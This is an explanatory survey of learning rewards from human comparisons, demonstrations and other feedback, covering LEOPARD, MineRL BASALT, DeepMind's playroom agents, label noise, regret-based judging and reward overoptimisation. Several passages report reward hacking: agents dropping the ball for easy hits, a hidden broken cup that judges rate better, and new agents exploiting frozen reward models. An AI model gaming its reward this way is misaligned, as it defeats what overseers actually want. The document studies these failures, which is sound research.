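In the Atari experiment, demonstrations mostly shaped the policy, while comparisons shaped the reward. LEOPARD, a 2025 method from Jason Brown and colleagues, trains the reward model on demonstrations and comparisons at the same time. It ranks demonstrations above the agent's own behaviour. It also accepts rankings of the demonstrations themselves and examples of failure, which it ranks below the agent's behaviour.

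All this information forms a partial order, meaning a ranking in which some pairs may have no order between them. Two of the agent's own trajectories, for example, have no order until someone compares them. The method gives each trajectory τ in the order the probability

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))), summed over every τ′ ranked below τ.

R is the predicted return and β is the reliability of the feedback. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, each of which is the probability that a trajectory is preferred to all those ranked below it. For a single comparison with β = 1, this is again the Bradley-Terry model.

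Suppose the better of two demonstrations has a predicted return of 3 and the other 2, while two of the agent's trajectories have 1 and 0. With β = 1, the probability that the better demonstration ranks first is 20.09 / (20.09 + 7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.64. The other demonstration is compared only with the agent's trajectories, so its probability of ranking above them is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67. The agent's trajectories aren't ranked above anything, so they contribute a factor of 1. The likelihood is the product of these factors, 0.43, and training would raise it by widening the gaps in predicted return between the two demonstrations and between them and the agent's trajectories.

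Brown and colleagues prove that if the negative log-likelihood is below log 2 (about 0.69), the predicted returns agree with every ranking people gave. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since in the example the value is 0.85 and the predicted returns still agree with every ranking. Brown and colleagues also penalise sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, because a smoother reward is easier for an agent to learn from.

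The researchers tested LEOPARD on two simulated robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), on landing a spacecraft, and on Cliff Walking, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. Programs supplied all the feedback, and each result is an average of 16 runs. The researchers first found how many comparisons alone, and how many demonstrations alone, LEOPARD needed to do moderately well. For the mixture, they used half of each amount.

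They also tested training in sequence, first learning a reward from demonstrations with a deep version of maximum-entropy IRL and then refining it with comparisons. For maximum-entropy IRL, alone or in sequence, the table gives the score from the best of four training settings on each task. Higher scores are better.

| Data and method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
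| Comparisons, LEOPARD | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Demonstrations, LEOPARD | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and demonstrations, LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and failed demonstrations, LEOPARD | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three, LEOPARD | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |
| Demonstrations, maximum-entropy IRL | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| Comparisons and demonstrations, in sequence | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |

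Given both demonstrations and comparisons, LEOPARD did much better on every task than training on the two in sequence. It also beat an adversarial method that uses both. Sequential training did worse than maximum-entropy IRL on demonstrations alone, though IRL had twice as many demonstrations. One possible reason is that the second stage can erase what the reward model learned in the first, which Brown and colleagues raise as a general risk of sequential training.

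Adding demonstrations to comparisons made a large difference in Cliff Walking and probably helped in Ant, but the mixture was not reliably better than demonstrations alone. It scored 630 points higher in Half Cheetah, where the standard errors were 386 and 555, and lower in Lunar Lander and Ant. Brown and colleagues call these results mixed and noisy, and say only that comparisons with good demonstrations do consistently well.

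Failed demonstrations lowered the score in Half Cheetah and Ant. In Cliff Walking, the paper calls the full mixture the best, but good and failed demonstrations together scored highest, at 883 against 514 for the full mixture. The averages for that task also exclude extreme runs, including two of the 16 with comparisons and good demonstrations and three of the 16 with good demonstrations alone.

### More than two kinds of feedback

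Using more than two types of feedback might help further. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of the agent's clips, descriptions, and comparisons of descriptions. A description, such as "states like these are bad", gives a value to a whole cluster of similar situations and actions. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each type, with 10,000 pieces of feedback, and used each model to train agents in ten environments of robots and simulated road traffic.

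Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, but they are the hardest to collect from people, who would have to judge an abstract group of situations. Demonstrations did best for a simulated swimmer. For the humanoid robot, they produced nearly expert behaviour even though the learned reward correlated poorly with the true one.

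Metz and colleagues combined the feedback types by averaging the predictions of all six reward models. One version gave more weight to the models that were more certain. On Half Cheetah, averaging matched the best single type. On a two-legged walking robot, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests, combining only some of the types worked better than combining all six, which suggests that a poor reward model can make the combination worse.

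This experiment probably understates what demonstrations can add to comparisons. The clips came from agents at 20 stages of training on the true reward, so the comparisons already covered skilled behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, demonstrations helped mainly by showing the agent behaviour it could not find by itself.

A person's choice between types of feedback can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues consider a robot near a patch of lava, where a person can either correct its path or switch it off. Someone who switches it off instead of correcting it probably thinks stopping is better than the corrected path. In the researchers' simulation, a program that took this choice into account ruled out more possible rewards than one that ignored it, as long as the person did not choose the type of feedback at random.

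### Minecraft tasks without a score

The MineRL BASALT contests tested these ideas on tasks with no true reward. In Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build with blocks, agents had to find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall, pen up animals beside a village, or build a house that matched the village's style. The organisers supplied human demonstrations, and teams could use any method. People then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one. A program used these choices to calculate ratings much like those in chess. The ratings are relative to the other entries, so scores from different years aren't comparable.

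*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes three quite different winners. The first-place team combined hand-written scripts, an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images, and a navigation policy trained by imitation, and its average score was 0.67. The second team used IQ-Learn on the demonstrations and scored 0.61. The third scored 0.55, while the organisers' cloning baseline scored −0.21. The top three scores were so close that a second round of judging might have ranked the teams differently.

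The third team tried the method of Ibarz and colleagues but ran out of time to collect human comparisons. It instead labeled comparisons automatically, ranking demonstrations above the agent's clips, the agent's clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but the agent trained on it did not visibly improve, so the team submitted only the policy trained by imitation. The labels may have been too easy to predict, since a network can tell a person's play from random play without learning what makes a good waterfall.

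In 2022 the organisers also supplied over 600 hours of demonstrations and VPT, a model that OpenAI had already trained on videos of people playing Minecraft. Agents could therefore move around competently from the start. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the results:

| Entry | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human players | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
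| GoUp (first) | Scripts, object detectors and a cloned policy | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copying actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | Cloning with more weight on rare actions | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | IQ-Learn combined with human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation, then a reward model trained on comparisons | −0.38 |
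| Random play | – | −1.35 |

The two entries that combined demonstrations with comparisons won prizes for research, but both scored slightly below plain cloning. This is weak evidence against the combination, because the entries differed from the baseline in many other ways. Milani and colleagues also limited each team to ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing on one graphics processor, shared among the four tasks. At the Atari rate of 750 comparisons an hour, two and a half hours per task would give about 1,900 comparisons, and people probably judge Minecraft clips more slowly. The winning team used its human effort to label images and write scripts for the parts of the task that people could describe exactly.

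People also found many of the agents hard to tell apart. In 2022, 65 crowd workers gave 3,049 usable answers, of which 28% to 44% were draws, depending on the task. In 2021, 80% of answers were draws.

### Agents in a simulated playroom

Using far more data, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team found a clear gain from human judgements. A person gives the team's agents instructions or asks them questions in a simulated 3D house with toys and furniture. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), the team first described such agents and improved on supervised learning of people's actions by using ideas from IRL and practice with a simulated partner. A later version, trained with imitation and an extra task that needs no labels, succeeded in 75% of its interactions with cooperative people in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021).

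*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) then added human judgements to the imitation agent. Ordinary comparisons worked poorly because two five-minute conversations about different tasks have little in common. Raters instead watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the agent got closer to its goal or further from it. If the instruction was to put a tissue roll in the bath, they would mark picking up the roll as progress and dropping it on the floor as a setback. The team collected about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 recordings, roughly 750 times the number of labels in a full Atari run.

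Each mark becomes a comparison between two moments in the same recording. A positive mark means the rater prefers the situation after it to the one before it, and a negative mark means the opposite. A network uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn a utility for every moment from these preferences. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility. If utility rises from 0.2 to 0.9 when the agent picks up the roll and falls back to 0.2 when the agent drops it, the rewards are +0.7 and −0.7, so the agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it.

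The agent then practised on replays of recorded sessions. The program restored a session's starting state and repeated the person's instructions while the agent acted freely. This is much cheaper than practice with live people, but a recording can't answer the agent's questions or react to its mistakes. The team also trained the agent to imitate people throughout, much as DQfD does.

On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, imitation stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The agent trained with both outperformed the imitation agent on all six scripted tests. It also outperformed an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters, so a larger network could not replace the human judgements. With live people, it succeeded 92% as often as a human in the same role (a figure caption gives 93%).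 Because this rate is relative to human performance, the gain over the 2021 agent isn't simply 92% minus 75%.

The team also trained agents on the rewards from the scripted tests. These agents did well on those tests but struggled with live people, whose requests vary far more than the scripts. A reward learned from human judgements was more useful here than an exact reward for a narrower task.

### Language models

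Developers of chat systems often follow the same order, first training a language model to imitate example answers and then improving it with comparisons, either through a reward model or with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In 2025, Brown and colleagues described this order as the standard way to combine demonstrations with comparisons. They also noted that work on language models makes little systematic use of other kinds of feedback.

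As in Atari, the demonstrations bring the model to a level where people can usefully compare its answers. They also influence it afterwards, because the model trained on them usually serves as the reference policy in the second stage. A large penalty for deviating from that reference can keep the model close to weak demonstrations, which was the problem in Enduro.

LEOPARD's advantage over training in sequence may not carry over to language models. The sequential baseline learned a reward from demonstrations and then retrained the same reward model on comparisons. Language models usually learn a policy from demonstrations and train a separate reward model on comparisons, so the second stage can't overwrite a reward learned in the first. Brown and colleagues say their method could apply to language models, but they tested it only on the four simulated control tasks.

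## How many comparisons are needed, and how reliable are they?

A full Atari run by Ibarz and colleagues used 6,800 comparisons, about nine hours of work at 750 an hour. Each comparison covers two clips of 25 steps each, so the comparisons cover at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or 0.7%.

Christiano and colleagues thought that reducing the number of labels further would help little, because the labels for an Atari run already cost about as much as the computing. That comparison is based on paying contractors the minimum wage. If only a surgeon or an engineer can judge the clips, labels cost far more than computing, and using fewer of them matters again.

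Later methods needed fewer comparisons on robot tasks. PEBBLE matched the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on three walking and running tasks with 1,400 synthetic labels, and it taught Hopper a backflip with 50 human labels. DeepMind's playroom agents, by contrast, learned from about 5.1 million marks. These numbers differ mainly because the tasks do, so there is no standard number of comparisons for a new task.

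### Does doubling the budget help?

Ibarz and colleagues list scores for agents trained only on comparisons, with two budgets of synthetic labels, alongside the corresponding scores from the 2017 experiments. Their agents used deep Q-learning, while the 2017 agents used a policy-gradient algorithm.

| Game | Q-learning, 3,400 labels | Q-learning, 6,800 labels | Policy gradient, 3,300 labels | Policy gradient, 5,500 labels |
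|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 5,000 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 |

More labels clearly helped the Q-learning agent in Breakout and the policy-gradient agent in Qbert. Pong needed very few synthetic labels. In Beam Rider and Qbert, the Q-learning agents scored lower with twice as many labels, probably by chance, since each score averages only about three runs. In Enduro, the policy-gradient agent scored zero with either number of labels because its problem was exploration, which more labels could not solve.

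People also give the agent less information than the number of labels suggests. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, most of the answers are ties. The reward model can learn from a tie that neither clip contains anything valuable, but it can't learn what a valuable event looks like from ties alone.

### Choosing which pairs to show

If most pairs are uninformative, choosing pairs carefully might reduce the number of labels needed. The 2017 experiments used pairs on which several reward models disagreed, but this made results worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that this method was no better than random choice on Atari and slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it.

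*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reported a better result. It is a benchmark of two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with labels from programs that imitate particular human faults. On a four-legged walking task with a budget of 2,000 questions, PEBBLE reached higher returns with pairs whose answer the reward model could not predict confidently than with random pairs. Choosing pairs that were as different as possible from one another did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

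The agent learned more from the uncertain pairs than from randomly chosen ones, even though the uncertain pairs produced more ties. If the reward model wrongly predicts that one clip is much better than the other, a tie corrects that error.

A program can't easily distinguish a pair of clips it hasn't learned about from a pair that is truly close. If three reward models all predict a 50% chance that the person will prefer the first clip, the entropy of the prediction, a common measure of uncertainty, is at its maximum. But the models agree completely, and the person's answer may not change them. Measuring disagreement between the models avoids this problem, though networks trained on nearly the same answers can agree and still be wrong.

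The timing of questions seems to matter less than their content. Lee and colleagues compared asking the same number of questions in every session with asking more at the start or at the end, and found no large difference in most of the B-Pref tasks. All three schedules kept collecting labels throughout training, so this result doesn't contradict Christiano and colleagues' finding that agents did badly when all the labels came at the start.

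### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues tried replacing clips with single frames in the robot tasks, using 700 labels generated by a program. Performance fell sharply, and they estimated that matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Because no people gave these labels, human confusion over single frames can't explain the drop. Each answer about a clip constrains the rewards of 15 to 60 steps at once, rather than the reward of a single step.

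Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, because the person still gave only one answer and the reward model had to divide the credit among more steps. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, but with longer ones the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose the shortest clips for which this proportion held, which were one to two seconds long.

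That choice minimises effort for events that fit into two seconds. In Qbert, Ibarz and colleagues found that people's answers did not distinguish clips where the agent coloured one tile from clips where it coloured two, although synthetic labels did. These small errors mattered little when the rewards were added up over 1,000 steps, and the reward learned from people's answers matched the game's score well.

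T-REX learned from a ranking of 12 complete games, which implies only 66 comparisons. Brown and colleagues contrast this with the 3,400 labels they attribute to the Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues, though the scores they quote for those agents come from the 6,800-label runs. But the number of comparisons is a poor measure of human effort when the clips differ in length. A person can judge a two-second clip in a few seconds, while comparing two games means watching both. If a game lasts three minutes, showing all 66 pairs separately takes 6.6 hours. A person who could remember all 12 games could watch each once in 36 minutes.

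### How much error a reward model can tolerate

Ibarz and colleagues measured mistake rates of 5% to 10% in their human labels. Their loss function, like the 2017 one, assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so the assumption allows for 5% wrong answers, the lower end of the measured range.

Even a modest error rate considerably reduces the information in people's answers. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a perfectly reliable answer provides 1 bit, one that is wrong 5% of the time provides 0.71 bits, and one that is wrong 10% of the time provides 0.53 bits. If the reward model can cope with errors, asking about new pairs is a better use of people's time than asking several people about the same pair. When three people each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, their majority answer about one pair is wrong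 2.8% of the time and provides 0.82 bits, while three answers about unrelated pairs provide 1.59 bits in total.

Ibarz and colleagues added mistakes to synthetic labels and found that error rates like those of their contractors made little difference in Atari games, except in Montezuma's Revenge, where they did serious harm. A likely reason is that real preferences are so rare in that game. If 2% of 6,800 pairs include a scored point, there are 136 real preferences. If the judge also mistakenly picks a clip in 5% of the other pairs, that adds about 333 false ones. The false preferences point in random directions and partly cancel, but a network with thousands of inputs can still find patterns in them.

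Errors did more damage in B-Pref than in Atari. Lee and colleagues tested one simulated judge that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time and another that followed the Bradley-Terry model, which made it less reliable when two clips were close in reward. PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method both often performed poorly with these judges, though they did well with judges that made no errors. The B-Pref reward models used a loss without the allowance for random answers, which may explain part of the difference from Atari. Softening the labels, so that the model never treated an answer as certain, did not help.

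The result for the second judge also qualifies the theory of identifiability. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry errors help because their frequency reveals how large a difference in reward is. But this kind of judge picks the better of two clips only 52.5% of the time when their returns differ by 0.1. With a few thousand answers, a program can't average out that much noise, and it loses more information about which clip is better than it gains about the size of the gap.

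Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with labels from real people. For each of eight Atari games, they showed crowd workers pairs of complete playthroughs and collected six labels per pair. They kept the most common answer and discarded pairs where the vote was tied or most workers were unsure, which left 54 to 59 pairs per game. The table gives the accuracy of these labels, the score of the agent trained on them, and the score of the agent trained on correct rankings.

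| Game | Labels that were correct | Score with crowd labels | Score with true rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 58.6% | 0.03 | 586.8 |
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Qbert | 75.9% | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 655.3 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 253.2 | 221.3 |

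The accuracy of the labels alone doesn't predict how well the agent will do. Enduro had the least accurate labels, and its agent learned nothing. Beam Rider's labels were hardly more accurate, but its agent scored as well as with perfect rankings. In Pong, nearly 80% of the labels were correct, but the agent did much worse than with perfect rankings. The paper's main text gives the range of accuracy as 63% to 88%, which leaves out Enduro.

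Which pairs people get wrong probably matters more than how many. Confusing two almost equal games does little harm, but a consistent preference for some irrelevant feature can lead the reward model to learn the wrong goal. In a separate test on Hopper, Brown and colleagues found that T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs. They created those errors by repeatedly swapping neighbours in the ranking, which mostly mixes up attempts of similar quality, so the figure may be too optimistic for other kinds of error.

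Some errors in a reward model can be harmless, as with Enduro in the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. The game awards points continuously according to speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point, and the program that supplies the preferences then prefers one of them. The reward model failed to predict many of these preferences. Its loss was more than four times the lowest possible value, the worst fit of the nine games. But it had learned that crashes are bad, and the agent drove well.

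### Rewarding effort instead of results

Human labels did worse than synthetic ones partly because people made mistakes. People may also answer carefully and consistently but teach a reward that differs from the game's score.

Ibarz and colleagues found this in three games. In Pong and Breakout, their contractor cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward therefore favored hits, and the agent could sometimes gain reward by letting the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractor marked clips down when the character died, although the game doesn't subtract points for a death. The agent learned to avoid danger by doing very little.

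The contractor who labeled clips of Montezuma's Revenge was presumably trying to help, since someone who knows that the key is on the other side of the room will prefer a clip in which the character heads that way. Ibarz and colleagues saw such preferences in the labels, but found that the preferences created "reward pits", where the agent repeats a rewarded movement without getting any further. They cite earlier work by MacGlashan and colleagues that also argued that people are bad at shaping rewards.

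This is too pessimistic as a general rule. Human judgement made Ant and Enduro easier to learn in the 2017 experiments. Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels beat synthetic ones in Beam Rider, and suggest that shaping was the reason. Rewarding progress seems to work when more of the rewarded behaviour always brings the agent closer to the goal, as approaching the next car does in Enduro. It fails when the agent can repeat the behaviour without getting closer to the goal.

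Instructions probably also contributed to the preference for hits. The guide that Christiano and colleagues gave their Breakout judges starts with hitting the ball, then mentions breaking blocks and not losing the ball. Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed their contractors in the same way, to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. In a 1.7-second clip, a hit may be the only visible outcome. But the Pong guide mentions only getting the ball past a paddle, so instructions can't explain the preference for hits in that game.

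Programs also labelled new clips more often, after every 100,000 steps, while people labelled them about every six hours, by which time the agent had taken roughly 1.2 million steps. People could therefore correct a bad habit only after the agent had practised it for some time.

### Do people judge clips by their total reward?

The standard reward model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, the idea on which contrastive preference learning (CPL) later built. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

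V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the best return that an agent could still achieve from a given state. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was the best available.

Their example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip stops just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, the car starts in a position where a crash is likely and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −1, a crash −100 and everything else 0. The first clip has a total reward of 0. It starts with V = 0, because the driver could still have braked, and ends with V = −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second has a total reward of −1, starts with V = −1 and ends with V = 0, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who compares total rewards prefers the first clip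 73% of the time, while one who compares regret almost always prefers the second, as most people surely would.

When results are partly random, the model compares each action's expected return with the highest expected return available, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the labelling screen can influence which they judge.

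Under the 2017 instructions, judges were to consider only what they saw in the clip. If the agent was already dead when an Atari clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play. People who follow these rules add up what happens in the clip and leave out what is about to happen, so they should fit the standard model better than people who simply pick the clip they like.

#### What regret reveals

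Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always determine the best policies, even if every clip has the same length and the judge never makes a mistake, whereas comparisons by total reward may not. Suppose a robot can reach the exit by jumping, which loses 4 points, or by walking two steps, which loses 1 point per step. Walking is better because it loses only 2 points in total. If each step lost 3 points, walking would lose 6 and jumping would be better. A judge who compares single moves by reward and makes no mistakes prefers a walking step to the jump in both cases. A judge who compares them by regret prefers the walking step only in the first case, because in the second the jump is the right decision.

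Regret also determines the constant added to every step's reward, which equal-length comparisons leave undetermined, because a bonus for every step changes which actions are best whenever the agent can delay the end of a task. Knox and colleagues tested the standard model on small grid tasks that ended at a goal, using both synthetic and human preferences. Because the model left this constant undetermined, it performed catastrophically unless they added a workaround.

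Comparisons have a further limitation when each clip is a single step, which is how developers usually treat a language model's response. The total reward of a single step, unlike its regret, doesn't depend on the discount factor, so answers based on total reward can't show how much people care about later steps.

#### The human study

To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the run. It lost 1 point for each move on a white road and 2 for each move on brick. It also gained a point for a coin and lost one for a roadblock. The regret model predicted the workers' answers better than the standard model, and the rewards learned with it from those answers tended to produce better policies.

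This is good evidence against total reward as a full account of human judgement, but the task favoured regret. The vehicle's moves had predictable results, and the researchers had trained the workers in the task. Judging by regret requires recognising the best action, and Knox and colleagues accept that people with less expertise will be less able to do this. A contractor who has played Seaquest for five minutes probably can't tell whether surfacing for air now is better than surfacing ten seconds later.

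Regret-based methods also have a short record on larger tasks. According to Hejna and colleagues, earlier algorithms worked only in simple grid worlds because they had to estimate regret from a reward that kept changing during training. CPL avoids that estimate, but its results with human labels were mixed.

#### When the reward model uses the wrong assumption

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by total reward. The program fits a number to each step so that the sums explain people's answers, and it treats these numbers as rewards. They are actually advantages, which are 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other.

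This need not be harmful. If advantages are used as rewards, the highest possible return is 0, and only a policy that always takes a best action achieves it. The agent also gets immediate feedback on every action, which makes learning easier. But comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine the additive constant here either, so the agent may still learn to delay the end of the task. The learned advantages, like CPL's scores, may also be wrong in another environment.

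The misdirected reward in Pong may come partly from this mistake. A person who prefers the clip with a hit might mean only that the agent did the right thing. In terms of regret, a hit is then worth 0 and a miss is worth less than 0, so the agent loses by dropping the ball to get an easy hit. A reward model fitted on the assumption that people compare total reward can match the same answers by giving each hit a positive reward, and the agent can then gain by dropping the ball. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

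### When judges see only part of what happened

Both models assume that the judge knows what happened in the clip. When the camera misses something important, people reward what looks good. Suppose a robot packs cups into boxes and the judge sees only the closed box. In one clip the cup is intact but the lid is slightly crooked, and the true return is −1. In the other the lid is straight but the cup is broken, and the true return is −10. From the lids alone, the judge infers returns of −1 and 0, and prefers the clip with the broken cup 73% of the time.

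Extra labels don't help with this kind of error, because every judge who watches the same video is likely to make it. Collecting labels throughout training lets people correct loopholes they can see, but it doesn't help here either, because the agent's behaviour looks better to them as it gets worse.

In the 2017 task of balancing a pendulum on a cart, the cart often left the screen, so Christiano and colleagues told people that a pendulum they could see standing upright was better than one they could not see at all. An agent trained on such answers has a reason to stay in view. However, the rule also penalises good behaviour that happens off screen, and it only works when people know that something is missing, which they would not when looking at a neatly closed box.

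If designers know what the video leaves out, they can add some of it, for example with a second camera or a reading of the force on the cup. Designers who want a robot that doesn't wear out its motors would have to measure its joint forces separately, because the clips don't show them.

### Richer and cheaper answers

The simplest improvement is to let people say that neither clip is better. On the four-legged walking task in B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that the agent learned more from a judge who could declare a tie, or skip a pair in which both clips were poor, than from one who always correctly named the clip with the higher return. A forced choice between two equally clumsy movements trains the reward model on a difference that hardly matters.

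Ranking several clips at once gives more information per clip watched. Four clips shown as two separate pairs give at most 2 bits. A full ranking of the same four clips has 24 possible orders, so it gives up to 4.6 bits, and it implies six comparisons. These comparisons partly overlap, so a ranking of 12 games contains at most 28.8 bits, not the 66 bits its 66 pairs could give if they were independent. LEOPARD already trains a reward model on rankings, and Hejna and colleagues show that CPL can use them too. However, people may find it harder to keep four clips in mind than two, and a hasty ranking will contain related mistakes. Rating one clip at a time avoids this, but only works if people keep to the same standard.

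A language model, or a vision-language model that can also take in images, could answer the questions much more cheaply than a person. Label errors would then matter more than cost. If the errors are random, more labels can make up for them. By the measure used above, labels that are right 80% of the time provide 0.28 bits each, so it would take about two and a half times as many to replace human labels that are right 95% of the time. If the model always makes the same mistake, such as confusing which of two similar ships belongs to the player, more labels only make the reward model more confident in that mistake.

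Overall agreement with people is thus a weak test of machine labels, just as overall accuracy was a weak guide to the results of T-REX. A better test would be to have people and the model judge the same pairs, then examine where their judgments differ, particularly on clips from the end of training, when the agent has had the most opportunity to find behaviour that the model rates too highly.

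## Does a learned reward hold up in new situations?

A reward model learns from a limited set of clips or recordings, and an agent that maximises the predicted reward can end up in situations the data didn't cover. This can happen when the agent's behaviour changes during training, when a developer reuses the reward to train a new agent, or when the environment changes.

### When the agent's behaviour changes

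When Christiano and colleagues collected all the synthetic comparisons at the start of training, the agents did badly, even with as many labels as in the other tests (700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game). The endless Pong rallies mentioned earlier came from agents trained this way.

Christiano and colleagues' explanation is that the agent visits different states as it learns, so early clips teach the reward model only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong, for example, loses almost every point. The reward model can learn from its clips that missing is bad, but the clips contain hardly any winning shots, so they give little evidence that winning a point is better than keeping the ball in play. An agent can then earn nearly all of the learned reward just by never missing.

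### Overoptimisation

When an agent is trained on a learned reward, the predicted and true rewards can rise together at first, but beyond some point the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation in language models. Measuring the true reward with people would have taken a very large number of labels, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model instead. Its scores supplied the labels for training other reward models, called proxies, and served as the true reward when the researchers optimised against those proxies. Both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, led to overoptimisation.

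The amount of optimisation is measurable as the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. For each response from the new policy, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to give it than the original was, then averages over responses. If every response has become 1,000 times as likely, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward approximately follows

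R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. With α = 2 and β = 1, the formula gives these values:

| KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.95 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −3.03 |

The true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is 2.72 here. If the formula still holds that far, the true reward returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, for any positive α and β. A developer who sees only the predicted reward can't tell when training has passed the peak.

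This also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods like direct preference optimisation (DPO), using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward. Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the original policy. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula. The evidence therefore supports the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formula.

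The same paper found that models with less capacity, or kept closer to the original policy, relied more on simple features such as response length. Correcting for length during training did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Developers would benefit from knowing how many more comparisons they need to delay the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the preference dataset but found no explicit law for its effect. Gao and colleagues themselves noted that α and β changed less cleanly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model.

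### Training a new agent on an old reward

A finished reward model should make a task easier to learn, if anything, because a new agent has a good reward from its first step. Ibarz and colleagues tested this on their nine Atari games. For each game, they froze the reward model from their most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

The frozen reward model did not work significantly better in any game than training the agent and the reward model together. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found loopholes in the reward, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores collapsed.

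Ibarz and colleagues found that this problem was only temporary when labelling continued throughout training. Scores sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but people or the labelling program could rank the new behaviour lower once it appeared often enough in the clips. Continual corrections therefore contributed to the original agent's good score.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied what makes such failures more likely. They trained agents on Half-Cheetah with a fixed 2,000 synthetic comparisons, collected over 50 rounds, and varied how long each agent trained between rounds. Total training ranged up to 8 million steps, with 1 million as a low setting. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

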